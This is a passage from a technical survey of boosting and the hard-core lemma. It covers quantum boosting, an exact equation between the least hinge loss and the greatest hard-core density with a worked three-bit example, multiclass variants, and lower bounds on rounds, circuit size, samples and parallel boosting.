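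In experiments on four real data streams, the basic algorithm had the lowest squared error on two and came close to the best competitor on the other two. The earlier online boosters each ran 100 weak learners and took 20 to 66 times as long per round.

### A quantum version

Abbas and colleagues also build their quantum booster from a hard-core construction. They use Barak and colleagues' construction instead of IHA, and speed it up in two ways.

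First, quantum search replaces the filter. At density 0.01, this reduces the work per example from about 100 draws to on the order of 10 steps. A similar method speeds up the density estimates for the projection.

Second, the algorithm projects only once every 1/γ rounds. Between projections, each update multiplies every weight by at least 1 − γ. For γ = 0.05, the density therefore stays at or above 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of its target. The number of rounds is still of order log(1/δ)/γ².

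If one call to the weak learner takes W steps, the total time is about W/(√δ·γ⁴), ignoring logarithmic factors. The corresponding bound for the classical algorithm is

W/(δγ²) + v/γ⁴ + 1/(δγ⁶),

where v is the VC dimension of the weak learner's predictors. The quantum bound grows more slowly as δ shrinks, but it isn't always lower. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.05 it is about 1.6 million times W. The first classical term is 40,000 times W and the last is 6.4 billion. Unless v is much larger than W, the quantum bound is therefore lower only for weak learners that take fewer than about 4,000 steps. It also assumes a memory that a quantum circuit can read in superposition, which Abbas and colleagues acknowledge would be very hard to build.

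## Comparing the best weighted vote with the largest hard-core measure

Every conversion so far loses something. The number of rounds limits s', and the smoothness of the distributions limits the density. In November 2026 Gopalan and colleagues proved a version of the correspondence that is an exact equation. One side measures how well a weighted vote can fit f, and the other is the greatest density of a hard-core measure. We can compute and compare both sides on a small example.

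### Hinge loss

Let f and the allowed predictors c₁, c₂, … take the values +1 and −1. A weighted vote gives each predictor a real weight λᵢ, which may be negative, and adds up the results:

v(x) = Σ λᵢcᵢ(x).

The sign of v(x) is the vote's answer, so the vote is right on x when the margin f(x)v(x) is positive. The **hinge loss** on x is

max(0, 1 − f(x)v(x)).

The penalty is 0 for a margin of 1 or more, 0.6 for a margin of 0.4 (even though the answer is right), 1 for a tie, and 2 for a margin of −1. Doubling all the weights removes some of the penalties for small margins but increases the penalty for every mistake.

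### The equation

Fix a number τ > 0. Gopalan and colleagues' theorem, in its form for two labels, equates two quantities:

The smallest value of the average hinge loss plus τ Σ|λᵢ|, over all choices of the weights λᵢ, equals the largest density μ(M) of a measure M for which the average of M(x)f(x)cᵢ(x) lies between −τ and τ for every i.

On the first side, τ is a penalty on large weights. On the second, it is the maximum correlation with f, weighted by M, that any single predictor may have. This correlation is an average over all inputs, so the advantage on M itself is at most τ/(2μ(M)). For example, with τ = 0.02 and density μ(M) = 0.2, no predictor has an advantage above 0.05 on M.

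One half of the equation takes only a line or two. Take any weighted vote and any measure M that meets the condition. Since M(x) is between 0 and 1, the hinge loss on x is at least M(x)(1 − f(x)v(x)). Averaging over the inputs gives

average hinge loss ≥ μ(M) − Σ λᵢ · (average of M(x)f(x)cᵢ(x)) ≥ μ(M) − τ Σ|λᵢ|.

So every vote gives an upper limit on the density, and every such measure gives a lower limit on the penalised loss. If a vote and a measure have the same value, both are the best possible.

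### Why the two sides meet

The harder half is that a matching pair always exists. The proof rewrites the hinge loss as a choice of weights on the inputs:

1. For any margin m, max(0, 1 − m) is the largest value of w(1 − m) for w between 0 and 1. The best w is 1 if m is below 1 and 0 if m is above 1. If we choose such a w for every input, we have chosen a measure M. The first side of the equation is therefore a game in which one player picks the λᵢ to make

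   average of M(x)(1 − f(x)v(x)) + τ Σ|λᵢ|

   small, and the other then picks M to make it large.
2. Let the second player move first instead. This doesn't change the value of the game, because the expression is linear in M and convex in the λᵢ, and the weights M(x) are bounded.
3. Now M is fixed. Write rᵢ for the average of M(x)f(x)cᵢ(x). The expression becomes μ(M) + Σ(τ|λᵢ| − λᵢrᵢ). If some rᵢ is outside the range from −τ to τ, the first player can make the expression as negative as desired by increasing the size of λᵢ. If all of them are inside the range, the best choice is λᵢ = 0 for every i, which leaves μ(M).
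4. The second player must therefore keep every rᵢ within the range and, subject to that, make μ(M) as large as possible. This is the second side of the equation.

Step 2 uses the min-max theorem again, in a form for convex functions called Fenchel duality. The error rate itself would not work there because it isn't convex in the weights.

Step 1 also shows that the densest measure gives full weight to every input where the best vote has a margin below 1 and no weight where the margin is above 1. Only inputs with a margin of exactly 1 can have weights in between.

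Other loss functions select different distributions of the same kind. *A Primal-Dual Convergence Analysis of Boosting* (2011) studies boosting as the step-by-step minimisation of a smooth loss. Its dual problem also ranges over the distributions on which no weak learner correlates with the target, as with τ = 0, but the objective is high entropy, a different measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its weight.

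### Where the factor of 2 comes from

The hard-core lemma starts from an error rate, so we need to relate that rate to hinge loss. A mistake under plain majority voting has a margin of 0 or less, so its hinge loss is at least 1. The error rate is therefore at most the average hinge loss. If every majority vote errs on at least a fraction δ of inputs, the average hinge loss is at least δ, and the equation gives a measure of density δ, the density Impagliazzo originally obtained.

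A random threshold doubles this. The rule clips v(x) to the range from −1 to 1, draws a threshold t uniformly from the same range, and answers +1 if v(x) is above t and −1 otherwise. Clipping never increases the hinge loss. For example, when v(x) = 0.4 and the correct answer is +1, the rule is wrong if t is above 0.4, which has probability 0.3, and the hinge loss is 0.6. If the correct answer is −1, the rule is wrong with probability 0.7 and the hinge loss is 1.4. The probability of error is always half the hinge loss after clipping, so some fixed threshold has an error rate of at most half the original average hinge loss.

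Suppose every weighted vote, at every threshold, errs on at least a fraction δ of inputs. Then every weighted vote has an average hinge loss of at least 2δ, so the equation gives a hard-core measure of density at least 2δ. Holenstein had already reached the same density, also with a random threshold.

Gopalan and colleagues trace the rounding step to agnostic learning, where it also removes a factor of 2. In *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2006) fitted a polynomial to the labels by minimising the average absolute difference. If the best allowed function errs on a fraction b of inputs, its average absolute difference from the labels is 2b, because each mistake contributes 2. Rounding halves this, so the final error is close to b. They could guarantee only about 8b for least squares, because each mistake contributes 4 and the analysis loses another factor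 of 2. With b = 5%, the two guarantees are about 5% and 40%.

The argument for density 2δ requires f to be hard for votes of any length, but the hard-core lemma assumes hardness only up to size s. Gopalan and colleagues state without proof that a vote among polynomially many predictors in 1/τ is nearly optimal. Sampling gives one such bound. With all weights at zero, the penalised loss is 1, so the absolute values of the best weights sum to at most 1/τ. If we draw T predictors at random in proportion to these absolute values, the sampled vote differs from the original by at most 1/(τ√T) on average. With T = 1/τ⁴, the hinge loss rises by at most τ. For τ = 0.02 this is 6.25 million predictors, far more than the few thousand rounds of the better boosters, so the equation easily gives the right density but loses much more in size than those boosters do.

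### Checking the equation on three bits

We return to the three-bit function, f(x) = x₁ if x₃ = +1 and f(x) = x₁x₂ if x₃ = −1, with the constants, the coordinates and their negations as predictors. When the penalty τ is zero, the theorem guarantees only that votes come arbitrarily close to the least value, but in this example a vote reaches it.

The vote consisting of x₁ alone, with weight 1, is right on six inputs and wrong on two. The six have margin 1 and hinge loss 0, and the two have margin −1 and hinge loss 2 each, so the average hinge loss is 4/8 = ½.

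For the measure, take the set H of the four inputs with x₃ = −1. There f = x₁x₂, and each predictor agrees with f on exactly two of the four inputs:

| (x₁, x₂) | f | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | constant −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | +1 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| (+1, −1) | −1 | wrong | right | right | right |
| (−1, +1) | −1 | right | wrong | right | right |
| (−1, −1) | +1 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

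Each negation is right where the original is wrong, so it is also right on two inputs in H. Every correlation with f on H is therefore zero. The density of H is ½, which equals the hinge loss of x₁, so no weighted vote has a smaller hinge loss than x₁ and no measure with zero correlations is denser than H.

Another measure with the same density as H gives weight 1 to the two inputs that x₁ gets wrong and weight ⅓ to the other six. Its total weight is also 4, and x₁ is right on half of it. Both measures fit the description from step 1, since each gives full weight to the two inputs with margin −1, and the six with margin exactly 1 may have any weight.

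The comparison can also be checked at any positive penalty τ up to ½. The vote x₁ then has a penalised loss of ½ + τ. Raising the weight of the six inputs from ⅓ to (1 + 4τ)/3 gives a measure of density ½ + τ, on which x₁ has correlation τ with f and the other correlations stay at zero. The 95-round run stopped on a measure of this form, with τ ≈ 0.055 and density 0.555, so that measure was the densest possible for the correlation that remained.

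The measure with weights 1 and ⅓ also follows from a formula that Gopalan and colleagues recover from earlier work on calibrated forecasts. Let p(x), between −1 and 1, be a forecast of the average label. Give x the weight

(1 − f(x)p(x))/(1 + |p(x)|).

This measure is as dense as possible if the forecast is calibrated, meaning right on average among inputs with the same value of p, and its errors are uncorrelated with the predictors under a suitable weighting. In the example, f agrees with x₁ three times out of four, so p(x) = x₁/2 is a calibrated forecast. The formula gives (1 − ½)/(1 + ½) = ⅓ where x₁ agrees with f and (1 + ½)/(1 + ½) = 1 where it disagrees.

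For larger classes, both sides are linear programs that a computer can solve. *Linear Programming Boosting via Column Generation* (Demiriz et al.) describes LPBoost, an algorithm that solves programs of this kind. In each round, LPBoost finds the best vote among the predictors it has so far, uses the dual program to set a weight for misclassifying each example, and calls the weak learner for a new predictor that does well under those weights. It reaches an optimal solution after finitely many rounds, and the final weights provide the hard-core measure.

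### A vote that succeeds where its members fail

No allowed predictor does better than a coin flip on H, but a vote among them can. The five-vote majority described earlier, with two votes for x₁ and one each for x₂, x₃ and the constant −1, is wrong on only one of the 8 inputs, (−1, −1, −1). That input is in H, so the majority is right on three of the four inputs in H, while each voter alone is right on only two.

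The margins on H, counted in votes, are 1, 1, 3 and −5, which sum to zero. Any weighted vote must have margins that sum to zero on H, because each member's correlation with f is zero there. So no weighted vote is right on all of H, but a vote can be narrowly right on most of H if it is badly wrong on the rest.

Hinge loss grows with the size of a mistake, so it penalises this pattern. With five full votes, the single mistake has a hinge loss of 6, and the average hinge loss is 0.75. The best rescaling divides all the weights by three and reduces the average to ⅔. The five-vote majority thus has half the error rate of x₁ but a larger hinge loss. Because the equation compares density with the least hinge loss, it doesn't reflect the majority's lower error rate.

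A larger vote can do much better. When an odd number T of predictors have one vote each, a right answer has a margin of at least 1 and a wrong one a margin of at least −T. If every predictor has zero correlation with f on a hard-core measure, the average margin is 0, so the majority can be right on at most a fraction T/(T + 1) of the measure's weight. Some sets of predictors reach this limit. For example, suppose 99 predictors vote on 100 inputs of equal weight, and all of them are wrong on one input. The other 99 inputs form a circle, and each predictor is right on 50 consecutive inputs, starting from a different place. Each predictor is therefore right on exactly half of the 100 inputs. Each input on the circle gets 50 right votes and 49 wrong ones, so the majority is right on 99 of the 100 inputs.

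Thus no individual predictor has an advantage on a hard-core set. The weak-learning condition fails there, so the booster's guarantee no longer applies. Some vote may still be accurate on the set, and a booster may find it by luck. For circuits, the size loss allows this, because a vote among many circuits of size s' can easily be larger than s'.

### Labels with more than two values

Suppose now that f takes one of k labels, and that a predictor gives each label a score. With two labels, we can describe a hard-core measure in several equivalent ways, as a set of weights or as label noise. With three or more labels, these descriptions lead to different lemmas. Gopalan and colleagues prove three of them, each with its own version of hinge loss and an exact equation:

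- **Uniform noise.** Keep the label of x with probability M(x), and otherwise replace it with a label drawn uniformly from all k. Find the largest average M(x) for which the predictors cannot distinguish the noisy labels from uniformly random ones.
- **Arbitrary noise.** Change the labels by any rule that makes them look uniformly random to the predictors. Find the largest fraction of labels that can survive.
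- **Indistinguishable labels.** Find new labels that the predictors cannot distinguish from the true ones but that differ from them as often as possible.

Now assume only that every vote, however it turns scores into a label, errs on at least a fraction δ of inputs. Apart from a small error that depends on τ, the guarantees are as follows:

| Version | Quantity | Guarantee for k ≥ 3 | For k = 2 |
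|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | average M(x) | none | 2δ |
| Arbitrary noise | fraction of labels that survive | 4δ/k | 2δ |
| Indistinguishable labels | fraction of labels that differ | kδ/(k − 1) | 2δ |

The guarantee for arbitrary noise is weak when k is large. Replacing every label with a uniformly random one already leaves a fraction 1/k unchanged, so the bound is informative only when δ exceeds ¼.

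Uniform noise is the most direct extension of the hard-core measure, but it has no guarantee, because a learner may always be able to rule out one wrong label yet have no information about the others. If it guesses uniformly among the remaining k − 1 labels, it is wrong with probability (k − 2)/(k − 1). With ten labels that is 88.9%, only slightly better than the 90% error of guessing uniformly among all ten.

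Yet this learner has zero hinge loss for uniform noise. That loss requires the scores to sum to zero and equals max(0, 1 − a), where a is the score of the true label. With k labels, the learner gives the excluded label a score of 1 − k and every other label a score of 1. With ten labels, for example, one score is −9 and the other nine are 1. The loss is zero because the true label always has a score of 1.

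By the equation, the largest average M(x) is then zero when τ is zero. The same result follows from the noise. Labels that look uniformly random must take the excluded value with probability 1/k. The true label never takes that value, so it comes only from the uniform noise, with probability (1 − M(x))/k. If the average M(x) is positive, the excluded value therefore appears less often than it should, and the learner can detect the difference.

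An example with three labels shows how much the versions can differ. Let f take only the labels 1 and 2, and suppose the predictors cannot distinguish its values from coin flips between the two. Any vote is then wrong about half the time, so δ is close to ½.

- Uniform noise fails, because label 3 never occurs among the true labels.
- Arbitrary noise can change each label to 3 with probability ⅓. All three labels then look equally likely, and ⅔ of the labels survive, which is exactly the guaranteed 4δ/k.
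- Swapping labels 1 and 2 everywhere gives labels that differ from the true ones on every input but look the same to the predictors. The guarantee was only ¾.

Boosting has the same difficulty with more than two labels. *Multiclass Boosting* (2023) shows that a weak learner that only beats a random guess among k labels cannot be boosted to high accuracy, though it still identifies incorrect labels. *Of Dice and Games* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2024) shows that with two labels, a guarantee on the weak learner's error is either trivial or enough for strong learning, even when the two kinds of mistake are weighted differently. With k labels, the error rate has thresholds at ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on up to (k − 1)/k. Boosting can reduce the error only to the next threshold below its starting value, or to zero if it starts below ½.

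With four labels, for example, a weak learner with an error of at most 70% on every distribution can be boosted to an error of ⅔, the same as that of a learner that rules out one label and guesses among the other three.

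## Judging which losses are unavoidable

The best boosters call the weak learner about log(1/δ)/γ² times, and the hard-core lemma loses the same factor in circuit size. Several lower bounds show that most of this loss is unavoidable. Some apply to every booster that only reweights its inputs, some to every proof of a certain kind, and some to the lemma itself.

### Calls to the weak learner

By Freund's lower bound, boosting needs on the order of log(1/δ)/γ² calls to the weak learner in general. In the version Prairie and Tan (2026) give in *Boosting with List-Decodable Codes*, for every booster there are a class of functions and a weak learner with advantage γ that force the booster to make at least that many calls. The class has a single function f for each input length, drawn uniformly at random from all functions.

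Because f is random, its values on other inputs give no information about f(x). Suppose the weak learner returns a new noisy copy of f on each call, which is right on each input independently with probability ½ + γ. On a smooth distribution over a large domain, the advantage of such a copy is very close to γ, so the weak learner does what it promises. (If the distribution puts most of its weight on a few inputs, the learner may have to draw several copies before one has the required advantage, but this reveals more only about those few inputs.)

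After T calls, the booster has T independent votes on f(x) for a typical input x, each right with probability ½ + γ. A majority vote is the best way to combine them, and it is wrong with probability at least about e^(−cγ²T) for some constant c. For this error probability to be as low as δ, T must be at least of order log(1/δ)/γ².

For δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a majority vote needs about 163 independent votes. Boost-by-majority needs about the same number of rounds. The earlier figure of 461 was higher because it relied on Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose here. So the number of rounds can hardly be reduced, even by a constant factor. Lowering δ to 0.01 raises the number to about 536, and halving γ to 0.025 instead raises it to about 655.

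### Proofs that treat circuits as black boxes

Lu, Tsai and Wu (2011), in *Complexity of Hard-Core Set Proofs*, used a similar argument to show limits on what proofs of the hard-core lemma can achieve. They noticed that the known proofs use no facts about circuits, work for any class G of predictors, and combine a few members of G by a fixed rule.

What Lu and colleagues call a **strongly black-box** proof has a fixed number q and a fixed rule that turns q bits into one. Whenever f has no hard-core set of density about δ against G, the rule must combine the outputs of some q members of G (possibly with repeats) into a predictor with error at most δ. As in the conversion theorem, such a proof can only give s' ≤ s/q. Lu and colleagues proved that q must be at least of order log(1/δ)/γ², which matches the best known proofs up to a constant factor.

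They again take a random function f, and let G consist of K noisy copies of it, each right on each input with probability ½ + 2γ. Two things then hold with high probability:

- **f has no hard-core set against G.** On a fixed set of density δ, a single copy has advantage below γ with probability at most e^(−cγ²δ2ⁿ) for some constant c. All K copies fail together with probability at most e^(−cKγ²δ2ⁿ). The number of sets of this density is only about e^(δ2ⁿ log(1/δ)), ignoring constants in the exponent. So if K is well above log(1/δ)/γ², every such set has some copy with advantage γ.
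- **No small group of copies predicts f well.** If q is well below log(1/δ)/γ², any rule for combining q copies errs on each input with probability at least 2δ, as in Freund's argument. The errors on different inputs are independent, so the overall error is almost certainly above δ, even after a union bound over all choices of q copies.

This does not settle whether the loss is unavoidable in the lemma itself, because the members of G are noisy random functions, which small circuits cannot compute. A proof that used a special property of circuits could still have a smaller loss.

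To rule that out, we need a function f that is δ-hard for size s, but for which every dense set has some circuit of size about γ²s with advantage γ on it. Showing that f is δ-hard for size s means proving a lower bound on circuit size, and complexity theorists have very few strong ones for explicit functions. Lu and colleagues wrote that such a result "seems to be far beyond our reach".

### Advice and majority gates

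Lu and colleagues also considered a broader class of proofs, in which the combined predictor may use the members of G in any way and may depend on an arbitrary extra string of bits, called advice. They showed that the advice must be at least on the order of log|G|/γ bits long.

A majority of t predictors never has a hard-core set on which all t do badly. On each input, more than half of the predictors agree with the majority. For t = 3, at least two of the three agree with it on each input, so on any set of inputs at least one predictor agrees with the majority on at least two thirds of them. In general, for odd t, some predictor has advantage at least 1/(2t) on any set.

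With t about 1/(2γ), every majority of t members of G is therefore a function without a hard-core set, and the proof must be able to produce a good approximation to each one. If G consists of random functions, many of these majorities are far apart from one another, so the advice has to specify which one to approximate. For γ = 0.05 and a million predictors, this requires about 400 bits, ignoring constants. Naming every member of a vote of log(1/δ)/γ² predictors takes about 18,000 bits when δ = 0.1, and Lu and colleagues suspected that this upper bound could be lowered.

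The uniform lemma of Barak and colleagues avoids this limit because its weak learner receives the current measure and uses it to find a suitable circuit.

Circuits of constant depth and moderate size cannot compute or approximate the majority of many bits, even with gates that count modulo a prime. But a majority of input bits has no hard-core set against the individual bits, so a black-box proof of the hard-core lemma would have to approximate that majority. Proving the lemma for such circuits, with γ as small as 1/n, therefore needs a proof that is not black-box.

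### A model case: the majority of k bits

Blanc and colleagues settled the question about the lemma itself in 2024. For every γ and every sufficiently large s, they showed that there is a function f with two properties:

- Every circuit of size s is right on at most 99% of inputs.
- For every set of constant density, some circuit of size O(γ²s) has advantage γ on it.

The analysis began with a simpler measure of computing power, the number of input bits that a predictor reads. A function that depends on only k of its input bits is called a **k-junta**. The hard-core lemma also holds for juntas, with the number of bits in place of the number of gates. In the model case, f is the majority of k bits, each +1 or −1.

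**Reading half the bits is not enough for 80% accuracy.** Given k/2 of the bits, the best prediction is their majority, because the unread bits are equally likely to lean either way. Let Y be the sum of the bits read and Z the sum of the others. The prediction is wrong if Z has the opposite sign to Y and a larger absolute value. Y and Z have the same distribution, so Z is larger in absolute value about half the time, and it then has the opposite sign half the time. For large k, the accuracy is therefore about 75%.

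**On every dense set, some bit has a small advantage.** Let S be the sum of all k bits. On any input, |S| more bits agree with the majority than disagree, so a randomly chosen bit has an average correlation of |S|/k with the majority. Usually |S| is of order √k, and too few inputs are near ties to fill a set of constant density. On a set of density c, the average of |S| is therefore at least of order c√k, so some bit has advantage at least of order c/√k.

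The hardest set of a given density consists of the inputs closest to a tie. For k = 10,000, the accuracy of a single bit on it is as follows:

| Density of the set | Accuracy of one bit |
|---|---|
| 1 (all inputs) | 50.40% |
| 0.5 | 50.16% |
| 0.1 | 50.03% |

If γ is a small constant times 1/√k, then γ²k is a constant. So the majority is mildly hard for predictors that read 5,000 bits, but a predictor that reads one bit has advantage γ on any dense set. The number of bits falls by a factor of order 1/γ², as the lemma allows.

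### From bits to circuits

The majority of k bits is easy for circuits, so Blanc and colleagues replaced each bit with a hard function. They divided the input into k blocks of b bits, applied a different function fᵢ to each block, and took the majority of the results:

F(X) = majority of f₁(X₁), …, f_k(X_k).

Any function of b bits has a circuit of order 2ᵇ/b gates. On every dense set, some fᵢ has advantage of order 1/√k, so a circuit of that size can achieve this advantage. It remains to show that for some choice of the fᵢ, an accurate circuit for F needs about k times as many gates.

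The blocks need different functions. Dietmar Uhlig proved that a single circuit with on the order of 2ᵇ/b gates can compute the same function on many separate blocks at once, so F would be too easy to compute if every block used the same function.

A second difficulty is that a circuit can approximate many of the fᵢ instead of computing a few exactly. Achieving correlation α with fᵢ takes only about α² times as many gates as computing fᵢ exactly. With the gates needed to compute one block exactly, a circuit could therefore approximate 10,000 blocks with correlation 0.01 each.

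This gives no real benefit. For k = 10,000, one exact block predicts F with 50.40% accuracy, while the majority of 10,000 approximations reaches about 50.32%. Blanc and colleagues proved the general statement by keeping block i exactly with probability αᵢ² and discarding it otherwise. The expected number of exact blocks is the sum of the αᵢ², so the resources needed stay about the same, and the expected error at most doubles.

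The lower bound comes from counting. If the fᵢ are random, a fixed circuit is close to F with probability at most e^(−k2ᵇ), up to a constant factor in the exponent. There are too few circuits with far fewer than k·2ᵇ/b gates to cover every possible F, so some F is hard for all of them. The proof avoids the obstacle that Lu and colleagues saw because it doesn't identify this F.

The result has no direct consequence for Yao's XOR lemma. Proofs of that lemma also lose circuit size, and it is still unknown whether they must.

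### A random function of a few variables

Kumar gave a much shorter proof in 2025. It uses a uniformly random function of the first k of the n input bits, with 2ᵏ of order s·log s.

For some choice of the function, every circuit of size s errs on more than a fraction δ of inputs, for any δ below 0.49. This is because a fixed circuit agrees with a randomly chosen function on at least 51% of inputs with probability at most e^(−c2ᵏ) for some constant c, and there are only about e^(s log s) circuits of size s, up to constants in the exponent.

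A much smaller circuit can still get a small advantage if we group the 2ᵏ inputs into blocks and store only the more common value of f in each. In a block of 1,024 inputs, random fluctuation makes the more common value appear about 525 times on average. Predicting that value throughout the block gives an accuracy of about 51.2%, with one table entry instead of 1,024. In general, blocks of about 1/γ² inputs give an advantage of order γ with about γ²s gates.

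This works on the uniform distribution, but a hard-core set can depend on f. It might contain equal numbers of zeros and ones from every block, which would make the table useless. Kumar solves this by first taking the exclusive-or of f with a pseudorandom function that has a small circuit. Any four of its values are independent and uniform, which is enough to guarantee that, for any distribution H, some choice of the function leaves clearly unbalanced blocks that together hold at least 2/11 of the total weight. The predictor looks up the stored value for the block and takes its exclusive-or with the pseudorandom value.

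The argument places no condition on H, so losing a factor of order γ² in size is unavoidable for this function even if the lemma guarantees only some hard distribution, however concentrated. The theorem of Blanc and colleagues covers only smooth distributions, and its advantage falls to δγ when δ is small.

Kumar's result also covers a wider range of circuit sizes s. It holds when s is between n and about 2ⁿ/n and is at least 1/γ^(2+ε) for some fixed ε > 0. The earlier theorem allows s as small as about 1/γ² but no larger than about 2^(γ²n)/(γ²n). For γ = 0.01, ignoring constants, no s satisfies the earlier theorem's conditions until n is above 220,000. For the same γ at n = 48, Kumar's range runs from slightly above 10,000 gates to about 5.9 trillion. Whether the extra ε can be removed is still open.

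A more important open question is how the loss depends on δ. The best version of the lemma has s' of order γ²s/log(1/δ), while these two theorems prove only that s' cannot exceed order γ²s. Kumar conjectures that the factor log(1/δ) is also necessary. He cannot prove this with his own function, because it is almost as hard as possible for size s and its construction is the same for every δ below 0.49. The gap is a factor of about 4.6 at δ = 0.01 and about 13.8 at δ = 0.000001. There is no gap for strongly black-box proofs, because Lu and colleagues' bound includes the logarithm.

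### Samples

A booster also needs more labelled examples than its weak learner. Blanc and colleagues found that the increase depends on whether the weak learner works on every distribution or only on smooth ones.

Suppose a weak learner works on every distribution and needs m examples to reach advantage γ. Let v be the VC dimension of the class of functions to be learned, which means that some set of v inputs can have any labels. On the uniform distribution over these inputs, the learner sees the labels of at most m and can only guess the rest. Its accuracy is at most ½ + m/(2v) on average, so v is at most about m/(2γ). By standard results, order v examples are enough for 99% accuracy. The overhead in examples is therefore only of order 1/γ, and Blanc and colleagues show that no smaller overhead is possible in general.

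This argument fails for smooth distributions, because the uniform distribution over v inputs may be far from smooth. Existing smooth boosters have an overhead of order 1/γ², and Blanc and colleagues proved that some classes require it, up to logarithmic factors. For m = 1,000 and γ = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, strong learning takes about 20,000 examples with an overhead of 1/γ and 400,000 with an overhead of 1/γ².

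The proof again uses the majority of blocks, with k ≈ 1/γ² blocks and 2ᵇ = m. Each function in the class consists of k tables with 2ᵇ entries each. Since each example provides one bit of information, 99% accuracy takes on the order of k·2ᵇ examples, or about m/γ².

A weak learner needs only about 2ᵇ examples. It keeps one table for each block, and for each example (X, y), it writes y into the i-th table at entry Xᵢ, for every i. The label y agrees with fᵢ(Xᵢ) slightly more than half the time, so each table is slightly correlated with its fᵢ. The majority vote of the tables then has advantage of order 1/√k on the uniform distribution.

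On other smooth distributions, the errors in different tables may be related, and the majority can fail. For example, all k tables might be right on a third of the inputs, while just under half are right on each of the rest. A table is then right on about two thirds of the inputs on average, but the majority is right on only a third. Blanc and colleagues replaced the majority with a random threshold, much as Holenstein did to reach density 2δ, which restores the advantage up to logarithmic factors.

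Efficient boosters have an overhead of 1/γ² even when the weak learner works on every distribution. The method with overhead 1/γ may take very long to run, and it is unknown whether an efficient booster can achieve the same overhead.

The number of examples a booster needs can also be expressed in terms of the VC dimension v of the weak hypotheses, instead of the number of examples the weak learner needs. The lowest error a booster can guarantee from m examples is then of order v/(mγ²), apart from a term for the probability of failure. Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, showed that AdaBoost's error is larger by a factor of ln(mγ²/v), which is about 5.5 for v = 10, γ = 0.05 and a million examples.

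These are worst-case bounds, and boosting with simple weak hypotheses can require far fewer examples. In *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners*, Da Cunha, Larsen and Zou (2026) measure how many are needed using the **γ-VC dimension**, the largest number of points for which the weak-learning condition holds under every possible labelling. It can be as large as v/γ², but for decision stumps, which compare a single feature with a threshold, it is about √r/γ when the number of features r is at most 1/γ². With 100 features and γ = 0.01, that is about 1,000, while the general bound gives about 46,000. Both figures omit constant factors, and the first also omits logarithmic factors.

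### Sequential rounds and parallel calls

Since the number of calls cannot fall in general, we might try to make many of them at once. A booster normally needs each hypothesis to compute the next distribution, so it makes its calls one after another. In *Optimal Parallelization of Boosting*, Da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Larsen (2024) determined how much a booster can reduce the number of rounds, p, by making t calls in each round.

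They consider boosters that learn from m examples and do about as well on new inputs as AdaBoost. If v is the VC dimension of the weak hypotheses, then, apart from some extreme cases,

p · ln t is of order v · ln m/γ².

Their algorithm reaches this trade-off, up to a small extra factor in t, by performing R boosting steps in each parallel round:

1. Draw many small samples from the current distribution, each with about v/γ² examples.
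2. Call the weak learner on all the samples at once and collect the hypotheses.
3. Look for a hypothesis in the collection with advantage at least γ/2 on the current distribution. Use it to update the weights as AdaBoost does.
4. Repeat step 3 until there have been R updates, then draw new samples.

Step 3 makes no calls to the weak learner, because it only tests hypotheses the booster already has. The distribution changes with each update, but all the samples come from the distribution at the start of the round. The chance that a given sample also represents the distribution after R updates may be as low as e^(−vR), ignoring the constant in the exponent, so the booster needs about e^(vR) samples to have a suitable one.

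*The Cost of Parallelizing Boosting* had used a similar algorithm a few months earlier, but its analysis required e^(vR²) calls per round. The table compares the two for v = 5, γ = 0.05 and m = 100,000, without constants and smaller factors:

| Boosting steps per round | Rounds | Calls per round | Calls per round in the earlier analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (AdaBoost) | 4,605 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2,303 | 22,000 | 485 million |
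| 10 | 461 | 5 × 10²¹ | 10²¹⁷ |
| 4,605 | 1 | 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | does not apply |

Even halving the number of rounds requires many more calls to the weak learner, and using a single round is infeasible. *The Impossibility of Parallelizing Boosting* (2023) showed that fewer than about ln m/γ rounds require exponentially many calls. It left open whether a booster could reduce the rounds from ln m/γ² to ln m/γ without a large increase in calls. The newer lower bound rules this out, since saving a factor of 1/γ in rounds takes about e^(v/γ) calls per round.

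In one extreme case, v is very small, and the weak hypotheses can label the m examples in at most about (m/v)^v different ways. If AdaBoost tries its old hypotheses before making a new call, it calls the weak learner at most that many times. The other exception in the lower bound allows t to be doubly exponential in v, but no known algorithm uses it.

In 2013 Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved that on the order of 1/γ² rounds are necessary, no matter how many calls a booster makes per round. Their proof applies only to boosters that are restricted in which distributions they may use, and the parallel algorithms do not obey this restriction.

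### Learning the exclusive-or of several copies

All these boosters keep the function f and change only the distribution. Prairie and Tan's booster changes the function as well, and for many classes it needs far fewer calls. It asks the weak learner to learn

f(x₁) ⊕ f(x₂) ⊕ … ⊕ f(x_k),

the exclusive-or (XOR) of f on k independent inputs, where k is of order log(1/γ).

Even a good predictor of f gives only a weak predictor of the XOR of f's values on several independent inputs. If a predictor of f is right 90% of the time, the XOR of its predictions on ten independent inputs is right only about 55.4% of the time. Prairie and Tan reverse this step, turning a weak predictor of the XOR into a strong predictor of f.

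1. Draw k labelled examples of f and combine them into one example of the XOR. Repeat this until there are enough examples for the weak learner.
2. Call the weak learner once to get a predictor h with advantage γ on the XOR.
3. Apply a **list decoder** to h. This is an algorithm that outputs a short list of candidate predictors for f, and with probability at least ¾ at least one of them has error below 1%.
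4. Test the candidates on new labelled examples and keep one that does well.

The method treats the table of values of f as a message, the table of the XOR as its encoding, and h as a copy of that encoding with almost half of its bits wrong. The decoder has to return a list because h may fit several messages. For example, if k is even, f and its negation have the same XOR. The list contains on the order of k/γ² candidates.

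The decoder turns h into a predictor that outputs f's values on a whole tuple of inputs, but this predictor gets the entire tuple right with probability only of order γ²/k. The decoder then fixes half of the inputs in a random tuple and records the predictor's output on them. To predict f(x), it puts x into the other half, fills the remaining places with random inputs and runs the predictor again. If the output on the fixed half matches the recorded output, the decoder accepts the output for x. Otherwise it tries again with new random inputs. For a good choice of the fixed half, a match is evidence that the predictor's outputs on the rest of the tuple are right too.

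One call to the weak learner thus gives a predictor with error around 1%. If AdaBoost uses this whole procedure as its weak learner, it reduces the error to δ in order log(1/δ) rounds, with one call per round. Ordinary boosting needs order log(1/δ)/γ² calls. For δ = γ = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is about five calls instead of 46,000.

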